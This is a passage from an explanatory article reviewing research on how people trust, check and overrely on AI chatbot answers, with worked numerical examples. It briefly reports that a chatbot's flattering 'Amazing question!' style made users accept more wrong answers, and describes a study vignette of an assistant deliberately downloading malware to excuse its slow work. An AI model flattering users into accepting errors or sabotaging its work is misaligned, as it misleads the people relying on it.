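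Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. People didn't get more of the real items right, as they should have if they had simply become more inclined to call everything real. They seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, at least just after using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned to leave the checking to the AI and become less vigilant. Participants may also have been tired or bored by the end of a third 40-minute session. No group did the task without AI, so the study can't separate these explanations.

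*Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, the MIT Media Lab, partly attributes poor performance without the chatbot to how the chatbot had behaved. People tended to do worse without it if it had given the answer straight away, and better if it had asked them questions. This is only a correlation, and people who were already good at the task may have had a different sort of conversation with the chatbot.

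The study didn't measure trust directly, but there are signs that it grew. Phrases such as "you're right" became more common in participants' messages, and the researchers' measure of agreement with the chatbot rose from 21% to 28.5%. The increase was mostly reasonable because, before the study began, the researchers had removed the six items the chatbot got wrong, so it was a very good source on the rest.

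Rani and colleagues also sorted participants into five types according to how their written comments changed. They classed 27% as starting out sceptical and coming to trust the AI, 12% as growing more sceptical and 21% as becoming dependent on it. These figures deserve little weight because the paper quotes the same person, with the same comments, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

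### When errors become rare

As chatbots improve, their users see fewer errors and may become less likely to catch the ones that remain, because it is hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. People who supervise reliable machines, such as pilots using autopilot, face the same difficulty, which researchers call complacency.

Complacency can be reasonable. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each missed error wastes half an hour of the user's time. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves an average of 4.8 minutes (20% × 80% × 30), more than the two minutes it takes. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves only 1.2 minutes, so a sensible user would skip it. The table shows the results over 100 answers.

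| | Chatbot wrong 20% of the time | Chatbot wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 100 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 5 |
| Minutes spent checking | 200 | 0 |
| Minutes lost to missed errors | 120 | 150 |
| Total minutes lost | 320 | 150 |

The user of the better chatbot misses more errors, even though that chatbot makes a quarter as many as the other one. That user is still much better off, because they save more than three hours of checking.

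Rarer errors also mean fewer reminders to be careful. The people who learned statistics from a faulty chatbot reported about 15% of its errors. Someone who noticed errors at that rate and asked one question a day would catch about one a month if the chatbot was wrong 20% of the time, but fewer than three a year if it was wrong 5% of the time.

An advisor's good record can also make people more likely to accept its next error. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people whose advisor had always been right were more likely to give up a correct answer on the last question if feedback had shown them how reliable the advisor was.

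People may also lose the skill to catch errors if they seldom need it. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used an AI tool to detect cancer became worse at finding it without the tool.

If a missed error wastes ten hours instead of half an hour, however, checking an answer from the better chatbot saves 24 minutes on average, so checking every answer is worthwhile. People who get used to not checking answers about recipes and film times may also not check the dose of a medicine. But in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One said they trusted ChatGPT completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

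## Does an error on one subject lower trust on others?

A nurse who catches a chatbot making mistakes about nursing has learned a little, though perhaps not much, about how well it will answer questions on pensions. Crichton thought that newspaper readers who spot errors on a subject they know learn nothing about the rest of the paper. How far the nurse's trust should fall depends on how much he trusted the chatbot before and on how well its accuracy on nursing predicts its accuracy on pensions.

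Suppose, with invented numbers, that he starts out believing the chatbot is right 80% of the time on any subject, as firmly as if he had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. He then asks ten questions about nursing and finds only five of the answers right. If a nursing answer is as informative about pensions as a pensions answer would be, he should add the ten answers to the earlier ones. That makes 13 right out of 20, so his trust on pensions should fall to 65%. If each nursing answer is worth only 0.4 of a pensions answer, the five right ones count as two and so do the five wrong ones. That makes 10 right out of 14, so his trust should fall to 71%. If nursing answers are no evidence about pensions, his trust should stay at 80%.

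| Weight of each nursing answer | Trust on pensions if the earlier belief was worth 10 answers | Trust on pensions if it was worth 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 79% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |

Full amnesia means behaving as if the weight were 0. That is a mistake only if the right weight is higher, which depends on how similar the chatbot's skill is across subjects. For most pairs of subjects, the right weight is probably between 0 and 1, because the same model writes both answers but is better at some subjects than others. As the last column shows, someone with long experience of a chatbot should hardly change their trust in it after ten answers, even if those answers have a weight of 1.

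### Three tasks and one assistant

Biswas and colleagues tested whether trust carries over from one task to another, using their simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each of the 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. Before each task and after every round, they estimated the assistant's chance of being right.

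People carried part of their estimate from one task into the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher than another person's at the end of one task typically started the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as irrational, because they assume that a rational person would ignore grammar when judging travel planning. That standard is too strict, because ignoring grammar would be right only for someone who knew that the two skills were unrelated, and nobody had told the participants that.

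A bigger problem is that the link might not be carry-over. Some people give high estimates for everything, so they would end one task and start the next with high estimates even if they had learned nothing in between. The researchers' main analysis allowed for this by giving each participant their own baseline, which reduced the link from 4.3 points to 3.0. Accounting for people's knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking made no further difference.

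But this method removes only some of the differences between people. In a stricter analysis, the researchers tested whether participants who finished one task with trust above their own usual level also started the next task above it. The link then fell to 0.4 points for every 10, which could easily be chance. Much of the original figure may therefore reflect some people being more trusting throughout.

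The stricter analysis may overcorrect, though, because each participant moved to a new task only twice. Suppose someone starts the second task unusually optimistic. They will probably still be fairly optimistic when they finish it, then start the third task in their normal mood. From the first move to the second, their estimate at the end of the previous task rose, while their estimate at the start of the new one fell. This pattern counts as evidence against carry-over even if some took place.

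The random order of the tasks allows a better test, because order rather than personality determined whether someone had just used an accurate assistant or a poor one. For each extra percentage point of accuracy on the previous task, people's starting estimate on the next was 0.088 points higher, which is very unlikely to be chance. The carry-over is real but small, since it implies that people who had just seen the assistant get 90% right would start only about 5 points higher than those who had just seen it get 30% right. For someone whose earlier belief counted as much as ten answers, like the nurse, a 5-point gap corresponds to a weight of about 0.1.

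That figure may be somewhat too low. By the third task, everyone had done the other two, so the comparison could measure only the effect of doing one of them more recently.

People were also slow to learn within a task. Before each task, participants said how their estimate would change if the next answer were right or wrong. The researchers used this to work out how firmly each person held their belief, and how much it should change under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Actual changes were about half as large. For example, someone who expects 80% of answers to be right, as firmly as if they had already seen ten, should lower that estimate by about 7 points after one wrong answer, but at this rate would lower it by only 3 or 4. Some of the weak carry-over between tasks may therefore come from slow learning in general, rather than from an effort to keep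 the tasks separate.

### Confident errors in mathematics or trivia

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used bets to measure how much distrust carries over. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 questions, each with the AI's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know the answers or look them up.

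The AI was normally right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the main experiment, it gave some participants five confident wrong answers just after the tenth question. Their bets fell by about 1.4 cents and didn't recover. In a follow-up, people who had seen five confident errors bet an average of 5.3 cents on the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. A single confident error lowered bets by about 0.5 cents, but that difference could be due to chance.

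The researchers then labelled each question as mathematics or trivia, and put the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. A little over half of the loss therefore carried over, while the other 0.41 cents applied only to the subject where the AI had gone wrong. (This half can't be compared directly with the weight of 0.1 from the previous experiment. It is a share of the trust people did lose on the affected subject, not of what they should have lost.)

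This is good evidence against full amnesia, but the bets don't measure trust in the answers themselves. Participants could also win money by betting that an answer was wrong, so a lower bet meant they felt less able to tell whether it was right. They had probably stopped believing the percentages. Carrying that doubt over seems reasonable, since a program that overstates its confidence in mathematics may well do the same in trivia. Finding that a chatbot is often wrong about mathematics is a weaker reason to doubt its trivia answers.

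### Do people expect an AI to be equally good at everything?

People may even carry over too much from one subject to another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 US adults answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores.

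Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw a poor AI's scores soon lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had on average been too low. Bad results on art history and cities seem to have lowered their trust on topics where the AI was better than they had expected, which is close to the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia.

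Kelly and colleagues conclude that people expect an AI's abilities to be more closely linked than a person's, even when the evidence contradicts this. In their experiment, the AI's scores varied between topics much as people's did, because the researchers picked a separate language model for each topic to match the scores of real people. A single model's abilities might be more closely linked, so the participants' expectation may be right for AI in general even though it was wrong for the AI in the experiment.

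### Judging a model by one answer

Trust that carries over can also affect which questions people give to an AI. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people use answers they have seen to form beliefs about answers they haven't. To measure this, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, moral philosophy and arithmetic.

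In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs didn't change people's estimates. This isn't necessarily amnesia, because one answer is very little evidence. If the nurse gave each nursing answer a weight of 0.4, a single wrong one would lower his trust on pensions from 80% to 77%, and many people wouldn't bother to report so small a change.

Vafa and colleagues wanted more pairs of questions that changed people's minds, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which ones would. Its predictions suggest that people mostly generalise between subjects that seem related. A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect beliefs about arithmetic. Wrong answers also had more effect than right ones. For random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46%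 after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT's training data had an unusually large share of pairs that changed people's minds, but the difference between them is more informative. If Crichton were right, a wrong answer on one subject would have no effect on beliefs about another.

The researchers also show that a more capable model can have a worse record on the questions people choose to give it. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while a better one can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. Users of the better model see it do arithmetic and advanced calculus, assume it can do all mathematics, and accept its wrong answers to basic calculus questions.

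Those users also get right answers to advanced calculus, so they aren't necessarily worse off. If they ask the same number of questions about each kind of calculus, they lose overall only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, so the danger is greatest when mistakes do serious harm.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring eight of them on how well BERT's estimate of people's beliefs matched the models' answers. A model scored well if people would correctly predict which questions it got right and which it got wrong.

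| | Score when right and wrong answers count equally | Score when a wrong answer counts 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the best score in that second case.

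But these scores don't show that anyone would have been safer with Alpaca, although the argument that a better model can mislead people more is sound. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers. The number of wrong answers hardly affects the score, because the researchers divided by the total weight of the right and wrong answers. The scores imply that people would give wrong answers from either GPT-4 or Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right, so a mistake by either model would fool them about equally often. GPT-4 would make far fewer mistakes.

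### Stupid mistakes and understandable ones

A chatbot's error may affect trust more if it is one a person wouldn't make. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI as they would a person. People doubt that a student who fails an easy problem can solve harder ones, and assume that a student who solves a hard problem can solve easier ones. But an AI may solve hard problems and still fail easy ones.

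The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a large group of adults 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT failed roughly one in five problems, however hard they were for people. But when 911 other participants predicted its results, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that were easiest for people and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

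An error also lowered people's expectations of ChatGPT more when the problem was easy for people. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. The size of the effect implies that failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong would lower the estimate by about 5 points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. The difference was larger for successes, where solving a very hard problem would raise the estimate by about 13 points more than solving a very easy one.

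Judging an AI in this way sometimes works. Google's AI Overviews, for example, did much worse on health questions where doctors had listed many points to cover. This approach was a mistake for these mathematics problems, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

In another experiment, carry-over led people to use AI for the wrong problems. On each of 60 problems, 117 participants chose whether to rely on an AI or a person, then saw whether their choice had been right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI for hard problems and people for easy ones. At the end, participants chose whether the AI or a person would do another ten problems of each kind.

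| | Chose AI for both kinds | Made the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a name and a human-like style | 34% | 55% |
| AI described as a "black box" | 15% | 73% |

Participants who chose the AI for everything seem to have seen it beat people on hard problems and wrongly assumed it would beat them on easy ones too. They only saw the results of their own choices, so those who stopped picking people for easy problems stopped learning how well people did on them. This mistake lowered their expected score only slightly, from about 14 of the 20 final problems under the best policy to about 13. A plainer description of the AI seems to have made people less likely to assume it was good at everything.

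Dreyfuss and Raux also tested real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents some of its useless answers. Half of the parents saw answers that were related to the question, and the other half saw answers that missed the point completely. The researchers give the example of someone asking which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, but advice on brands of baby food would be baffling.

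Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but the baffling ones reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen baffling answers chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Very few in either group then used Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%). Most of its answers were very useful, so the parents who saw the baffling ones may have missed out on a good source.

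Similar results exist for other kinds of AI. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people tend to underestimate object-detection software if it fails on pictures that look easy. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people expected GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems to be more like human choices than they were.

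This could affect experts in two opposite ways. A housing lawyer may find a question about deposits so basic that a wrong answer makes them distrust the chatbot on every subject. Or the lawyer may consider housing law difficult, forgive the error, and keep trusting the chatbot about cooking. The second reaction would look like Gell-Mann amnesia, but it would be sensible if the chatbot really did make more errors on housing law. None of these experiments compared experts with non-experts, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

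Their percentages are also out of date. The real models they used were GPT-4, GPT-4o and older ones, and a current model would presumably solve nearly all of the school mathematics problems. The way people generalise may also have changed, since Vafa and colleagues point out that it may shift as people come to understand language models better.

### Distrust of one AI can spread to others

Some people who lose trust in one AI also lose trust in others. Biswas and colleagues describe experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms, a "one bad apple" effect. In 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, more than 3,000 people read about mistakes in government welfare programmes. Participants thought worse of other AIs doing similar work when an AI had made the mistake, but their opinion of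 other people in such jobs changed less when a person had made it.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a similar pattern in moral judgements. Participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, this lowered their opinion of assistants of the same kind in general, whether chatbot or human. The second, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs and all humans. An AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but a human's misconduct no longer lowered opinions of humans.

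These participants were judging bad behaviour in a made-up story, not the accuracy of answers they had received, so the result may not apply to someone who catches ChatGPT in a factual error. It would make some sense if it did, because companies train their chatbots on similar text by similar methods, so one chatbot's mistake is some evidence that others make similar mistakes. It is weaker evidence about an unrelated program, such as one that forecasts electricity demand, even though people may call both AI.

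### From one's own job to an unfamiliar subject

These experiments suggest that full amnesia, where people behave as if the errors had never happened, is generally unlikely. When the simulated AI made confident errors in one subject, people as a group became more careful about the other. When the assistant did badly at one task, they expected slightly less of it on the next. Some people adjusted too little, and others probably too much.

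However, none of the experiments tested the situation Crichton described, where people turn from their own profession to a field they know little about. The participants were mostly members of the public doing tasks the researchers had chosen. More importantly, they didn't have to find the errors themselves. In the experiments on carry-over between subjects, the researchers told them which answers were right, usually for both subjects, but nobody does this for the nurse asking about pensions.

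Because of that difference, trust lowered by errors on one subject could rise again even if the person remembers them. Suppose the nurse gives the nursing errors a weight of 0.4, so his trust on pensions falls to 71%, as it should. Over the next year, he asks the chatbot 60 questions about pensions. It gets 18 wrong, but he notices only two, because he catches about 10% of errors on a subject he doesn't know. If he counts the other 58 answers as right and adds all 60 to his starting tally of 10 right out of 14, he gets 68 out of 74. His trust therefore rises to 92%, although the chatbot is right only 70% of the time.

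A colleague who started with the same belief but never tested the chatbot on nursing would end the year at 94%. Seeing the chatbot's five errors on nursing would then have lowered the nurse's trust by only two percentage points, even though he could still describe them all.

The calculation assumes that the nurse counts an answer as right if nothing seemed wrong with it. If he counted only the answers he had checked, his trust would stay near 71% until he had better evidence. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an advisor's record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback, so some of them may have treated unchecked answers much as the nurse does. But those experiments lasted only one session. To find out whether caution learned at work lasts on other subjects, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask how much they trust answers about their work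 and about other subjects.

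## Do people check AI answers, and does checking help?

The nurse gradually came to trust the chatbot on pensions again because he counted every answer he hadn't checked as right. Checking would solve that problem if people did it and if it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The most detailed evidence on both points comes from Yazan and colleagues, who used a browser extension to record the pages people opened, so they didn't have to rely on what participants remembered or admitted.

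### Some people always check and others never do

The 199 participants answered six hard factual questions, and half of the chatbot answers they saw were wrong. Checking was easy because a button under the chatbot opened Google's results for the question. Participants earned 10p for each right answer.

Most people checked either every answer or none. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (any page that wasn't an AI tool) for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from the chatbot's own links.

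People were no more likely to open an ordinary page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Many said afterwards that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the wrong answers evidently sounded about as plausible as the right ones.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other pages. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to prior trust, but they measured trust only at the end of the study, so checking may also have lowered trust.

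The extension recorded at least one page visit for 72% of participants. This figure probably overstates how much people check at home, because many others dropped out when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that researchers could see which pages they opened.

### Did checking make them more accurate?

The researchers' statistical model implies that, on a question of typical difficulty, people using the neutral chatbot answered correctly about 70% of the time when it was right and about 23% of the time when it was wrong. People shown a wrong answer did about as well as if they had guessed among the four options (25%), even though they could check it on the web. Users also rejected about 30% of the chatbot's right answers.

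The table shows how other measures were linked to accuracy. Each number is the factor by which the odds of a right answer differed for a one-standard-deviation rise in the measure, roughly the step from an average person to one who scores higher than five out of six people. A number below 1 means lower odds.

| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
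| Felt familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Belief that the question was hard for a chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Familiarity with AI terms | no clear link | 1.5 |
| Pages opened from other AI tools | 1.7 | no clear link |
| Ordinary web pages opened | no clear link | no clear link |

Trust and a feeling of familiarity were both associated with accepting the chatbot's answer, which helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Believing that a question was too hard for a chatbot was associated with rejecting its answer, and with slightly lower accuracy across all the questions. The difficulty rating is hard to interpret because people gave it after answering, and someone who had already decided the chatbot was wrong would naturally rate the question as hard for it.

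The table shows only correlations, so it can't establish that any of these measures made people more or less accurate. The researchers randomly assigned which answers were wrong, whether the chatbot had a warm or neutral style, and the order of the questions, but they didn't randomly assign any of the measures in the table.

Opening ordinary web pages made no difference, but the researchers had chosen questions on which the web is confusing. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The wrong answer was French Guiana, which has the most but is a French territory, not a country. Another was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who looked up either wrong answer could easily find support for it. The experiment is a good test of checking when sources disagree,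 but a poor guide to checking simple facts such as a train time or the capital of Mongolia.

Even so, checking may often be shallow. Participants mostly said they looked for agreement between sources, and they had already read the chatbot's answer by then. Yazan and colleagues think many participants stopped once a single page agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and others on medical questions, in which people who searched the web followed the AI less blindly and were more accurate. But overall, people with the AI still did worse than people without it.

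### "Amazing question!"

The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and an offer to explore the topic together. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, raising a typical participant's chance of agreeing from about 35% to about 53%.

Warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect was nearly as large when it was right and only just missed significance. Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, so some of those persuaded to accept a wrong answer would probably have picked a different wrong answer otherwise.

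### What people click on after an AI answer

In ordinary searches, people rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI Overview, they clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits.

| After visiting a Google search page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
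|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows AI Overviews more often for some searches, especially long ones and questions, so people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the wording of the search and people's individual habits and still found the differences in clicking, but it makes no claim about cause.

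An experiment has since shown that Overviews do reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people in the US use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed the Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people either noticed no change or weren't sure.

On searches that triggered an Overview, people who were shown it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who weren't. Of the searches with the Overview, 72% led to no such click, versus 54% of those without it. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected. The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appear.

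In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that figure refers to searches with an Overview, people clicked those links roughly three times per hundred searches, more than in Pew's data but still very few. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of all US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website.

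None of this proves that people are careless. Someone who wants to know the height of the Eiffel Tower has no reason to open a page about it, and someone else may compare the Overview with the excerpts below it without clicking. People also click for reasons other than checking. But the experiment shows that Overviews stop people from opening pages they would otherwise have opened, and some of those pages would have contradicted the Overview.

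People don't seem to gain much from AI Overviews. Those who lost them reported finding information just as easily and being just as satisfied with the results.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Reading only the AI's answer does little harm when the answer is right. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to imagine they owned a delivery business and choose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. Those with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer searches and enjoyed the task more. When the tool's information was reliable, they chose about as accurately as people using the search engine.

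The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last pair because they knew the tool tended to get its cargo space wrong. It often gave the figure with the back seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. People relied too much on the wrong figure. They could have caught the mistake by asking again about the seats, but only if they had thought the seats might be the problem.

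Yazan and colleagues cite a similar result by Si and others. People who used ChatGPT to check claims were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. In both cases, average accuracy looks reassuring because the AI was usually right.

In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) found a much larger gap on a subject about which ChatGPT 3.5 gave poor answers. They asked people in India and Ireland to use either ChatGPT or Google to find out which LGBTQIA+ politicians had won office there. The table shows how many of the 25 people in each Indian group got the right answer.

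| Question | ChatGPT 3.5 | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First member of a state assembly | 3 | 24 |
| Members of the national parliament | 12 | 25 |
| Members of village councils | 0 | 21 |

In Ireland, ChatGPT gave only eight of 34 people (24%) the name of Leo Varadkar, an openly gay prime minister, while 64% of the group using Google found him.

ChatGPT invented some politicians and wrongly described some real ones as gay. In interviews, one participant defended the claim that a politician was gay by pointing out that the man had long hair, no beard and trouble in his marriage. Another had never heard of the politician ChatGPT named, but concluded that "this must be true" because the supposed election took place in 2021, within the period ChatGPT's training data covered. Both participants checked whether the answer fitted with other things they believed, which does not catch plausible errors.

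The study is weaker evidence of people's willingness to check than its authors suggest. The ChatGPT group had to use only ChatGPT during the task, so nobody could check its answers until the task was over. Few checked afterwards, but by then participants had no particular reason to care about the answer. The gap between the tools is also out of date, because current chatbots can search the web.

### When searching makes things worse

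Searching online to check a news article can make people more likely to believe it when it is false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect across five experiments in which people judged whether articles were true, some after searching online. Yazan and colleagues put the increase in the chance of rating a false or misleading article as true at 18–22%.

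In *People Trust Themselves More Than They Trust the News. They Shouldn’t*, Nelson, Sanderson and Lewis explain that the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. People often got these results when they pasted in the article's headline or web address. Few reliable outlets write about an obscure false story, so a search for its exact words mostly finds other sites that repeat it.

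These experiments used news articles, not AI answers. With AI answers, the danger probably depends on where the error came from. If the model made up a claim, such as that poetry boosts memory by 27%, a search may find no page that repeats it, which is a useful warning. If the model took the error from a bad web page, like the one about the hot-dog-eating championship, a search may lead back to that page. Searching for the question is probably safer than searching for the chatbot's answer, because someone who searches for "Bob Marley museum 1987" will mostly find pages that mention 1987.

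### Do warnings and highlighting help?

A design that makes people doubt every answer will reduce overreliance, but it will also make them reject more right answers. As an invented example, suppose people normally accept 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, and a warning lowers these rates to 60% and 80%. The table shows the warning's effect over 100 answers.

| | Chatbot right 50% of the time | Chatbot right 90% of the time |
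|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers people no longer accept | 10 | 2 |
| Right answers people no longer accept | 5 | 9 |

The warning appears worthwhile in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong. With the better chatbot, it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, which may be true for drug doses but is not true for film times.

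Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of presenting AI advice with 400 people and measured two kinds of mistake, following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that didn't state the answer directly.

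The designs reduced overreliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general, so people also lost some of the benefit of good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. Guidance without a direct answer made people rely more on their own judgement, but they took considerably longer. Highlighting affected reliance least and worsened people's opinion of the advice. People's confidence also tended to rise more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

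Highlighting worked much better in a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which people chose between SUVs. When colours marked the facts that were more likely to be wrong, participants spotted substantially more of the errors and made better decisions, and most other measures hardly changed. This may be because the highlighting showed them exactly what to look up again, such as a cargo figure. In the other tasks, a highlighted word in an argument about logic showed only that the model might have chosen a different word, and people could not look up the number of jellybeans in a jar that the researchers had filled.

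A chatbot can also express doubt in words. The experiments on stated certainty showed that this helps readers recognise doubtful answers if the doubt matches the model's internal confidence. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot for science and mathematics learners that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Doubt expressed in every reply can't show learners which answers are wrong, and those who give up on the chatbot also lose its good explanations. The researchers conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible.

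Their other design, a less wordy chatbot, helped learners notice faulty logic but didn't lead them to use other resources more. Shorter answers may therefore help careful readers find errors that are visible on the page, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. They offer no obvious help with a wrong date, which readers can discover only by looking elsewhere.

### Training and second opinions

None of these studies shows that teaching people how language models fail makes them better at catching errors. The most encouraging evidence is from Yazan and colleagues, who found that people who said they were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. These people didn't check more often than others, so perhaps they were better at judging what they found.

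But people who know the terms may just be better educated or better at searching, and these people rated their own knowledge. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course, and a wrong diagnosis from the AI still misled many of them. A trial that randomly assigned ordinary users to such a course, then tested them on both right and wrong answers, would give better evidence than another survey.

Yazan and colleagues also suggest asking a second AI, since participants who used other AI tools were more accurate, but their own analysis gives some reason for caution. People who opened more AI pages overall did better, but each person did no better on the questions where they opened more pages. If the second AI's answers had helped, people should have gained most on those questions, unless they opened the extra pages mainly for the hardest ones. The link with accuracy was also clear only when the first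 chatbot was right, so a second AI may have reassured people about right answers without correcting many wrong ones.

The more often two chatbots make the same mistakes, the less one can help as a check on the other. Suppose each is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and they give the same wrong answer to five.

| | Questions | First chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots agree | 90 | 85 (94%) |
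| The chatbots disagree | 10 | 5 (50%) |

Asking the second chatbot has revealed half of the first one's errors and left the user with ten answers to look into instead of a hundred. But when the chatbots disagree, the user can't tell which is right, so the second answer mainly shows what to check elsewhere. If the two made all the same mistakes, they would never disagree and the second would add nothing. Shared mistakes are especially likely on questions like those about French Guiana and Venezuela, because both chatbots may find the same misleading pages.

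### Testing a chatbot on a subject you know

Another remedy, suggested by Crichton's story, is to test a chatbot on your own subject before trusting it on others. Your own subject is the one area where you can catch a good share of the errors, and you can count them instead of relying on a vague memory of past mistakes.

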